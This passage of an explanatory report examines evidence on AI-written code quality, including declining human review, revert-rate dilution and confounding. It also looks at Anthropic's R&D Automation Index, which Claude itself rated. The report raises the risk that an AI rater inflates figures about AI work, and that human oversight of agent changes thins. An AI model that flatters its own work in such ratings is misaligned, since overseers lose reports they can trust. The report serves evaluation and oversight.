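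The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. A merge in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of good code than a merge in 2024, so merges alone don't show that the AI's code was about as good as what came before. The company also measured its own success by merges, which gave people a reason to approve changes.

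Other projects have the same problem. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, though somebody may have looked at them without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it, rather than a general habit of accepting AI code without review.

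Reverts are better evidence than merges because they reflect what happened after the code went into use. But they come late, and only if someone notices the fault and chooses to remove the change instead of patching it. The delay can also make a growing team look more careful than it is. Suppose developers merge 100 changes in March and 200 in April, and always revert 5 per cent of a month's changes one month later. In April they revert 5 changes and merge 200, which looks like a revert rate of 2.5 per cent. He et al. warn about this dilution. An evaluator can avoid it by tracking every change for the same period, say 90 days, and leaving out changes merged less than 90 days ago.

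Waiting doesn't remove confounding, which arises when the AI's changes differ from the others in some way that also affects the outcome. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusted for size, and found that AI-written changes were merged as often as the rest. Developers may still have given the AI the safer jobs. The researchers also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-written code, and found no clear increase relative to new features. They couldn't see which files each fix touched, so they call this result only suggestive.

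They conclude only that the figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. To learn whether an agent's code is as good as a person's, a company would have to assign suitable tasks at random to agents or people, follow the code from both for the same period, and have people review a sample without knowing who wrote it.

### A company's measure of its own work

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages. At AL3, Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude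 led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic notes in its announcement that its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also acknowledges that standard methods are lacking and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

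A lenient rater could considerably inflate the headline figure of 26 per cent at AL4, because most of the work is rated one level below. With more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above, at least 64 per cent is at AL3. If the rater had wrongly promoted one in ten of the tasks that belonged at AL3, about 7 of the 26 percentage points would be mistakes. An error of that size is quite possible, because "large parts" and "most" of a task are close in meaning.

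The rise since February is harder to dismiss, because a rater with a constant bias would distort both figures in the same direction, and a change from under 1 to 26 per cent is large. This holds only if the rater, instructions and kinds of records were the same in both months, which an outsider can't confirm without access to the records. The index also doesn't measure the quality of the work. An agent could lead a project that its supervisor later throws away, as the two rejected papers show.

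Anthropic previously tried to measure this kind of thing by surveying its staff about model use. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Using work records avoids some of the problems with people's impressions, but here the rater may also be biased.

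As with any LLM judge, the remedy is to have people rate a random sample, and here those people should come from outside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which should be enough for them to rate such a sample. Until someone does, the 26 per cent is Anthropic's estimate of its own work, and it can be used to follow a trend inside the company but not to compare it with another.
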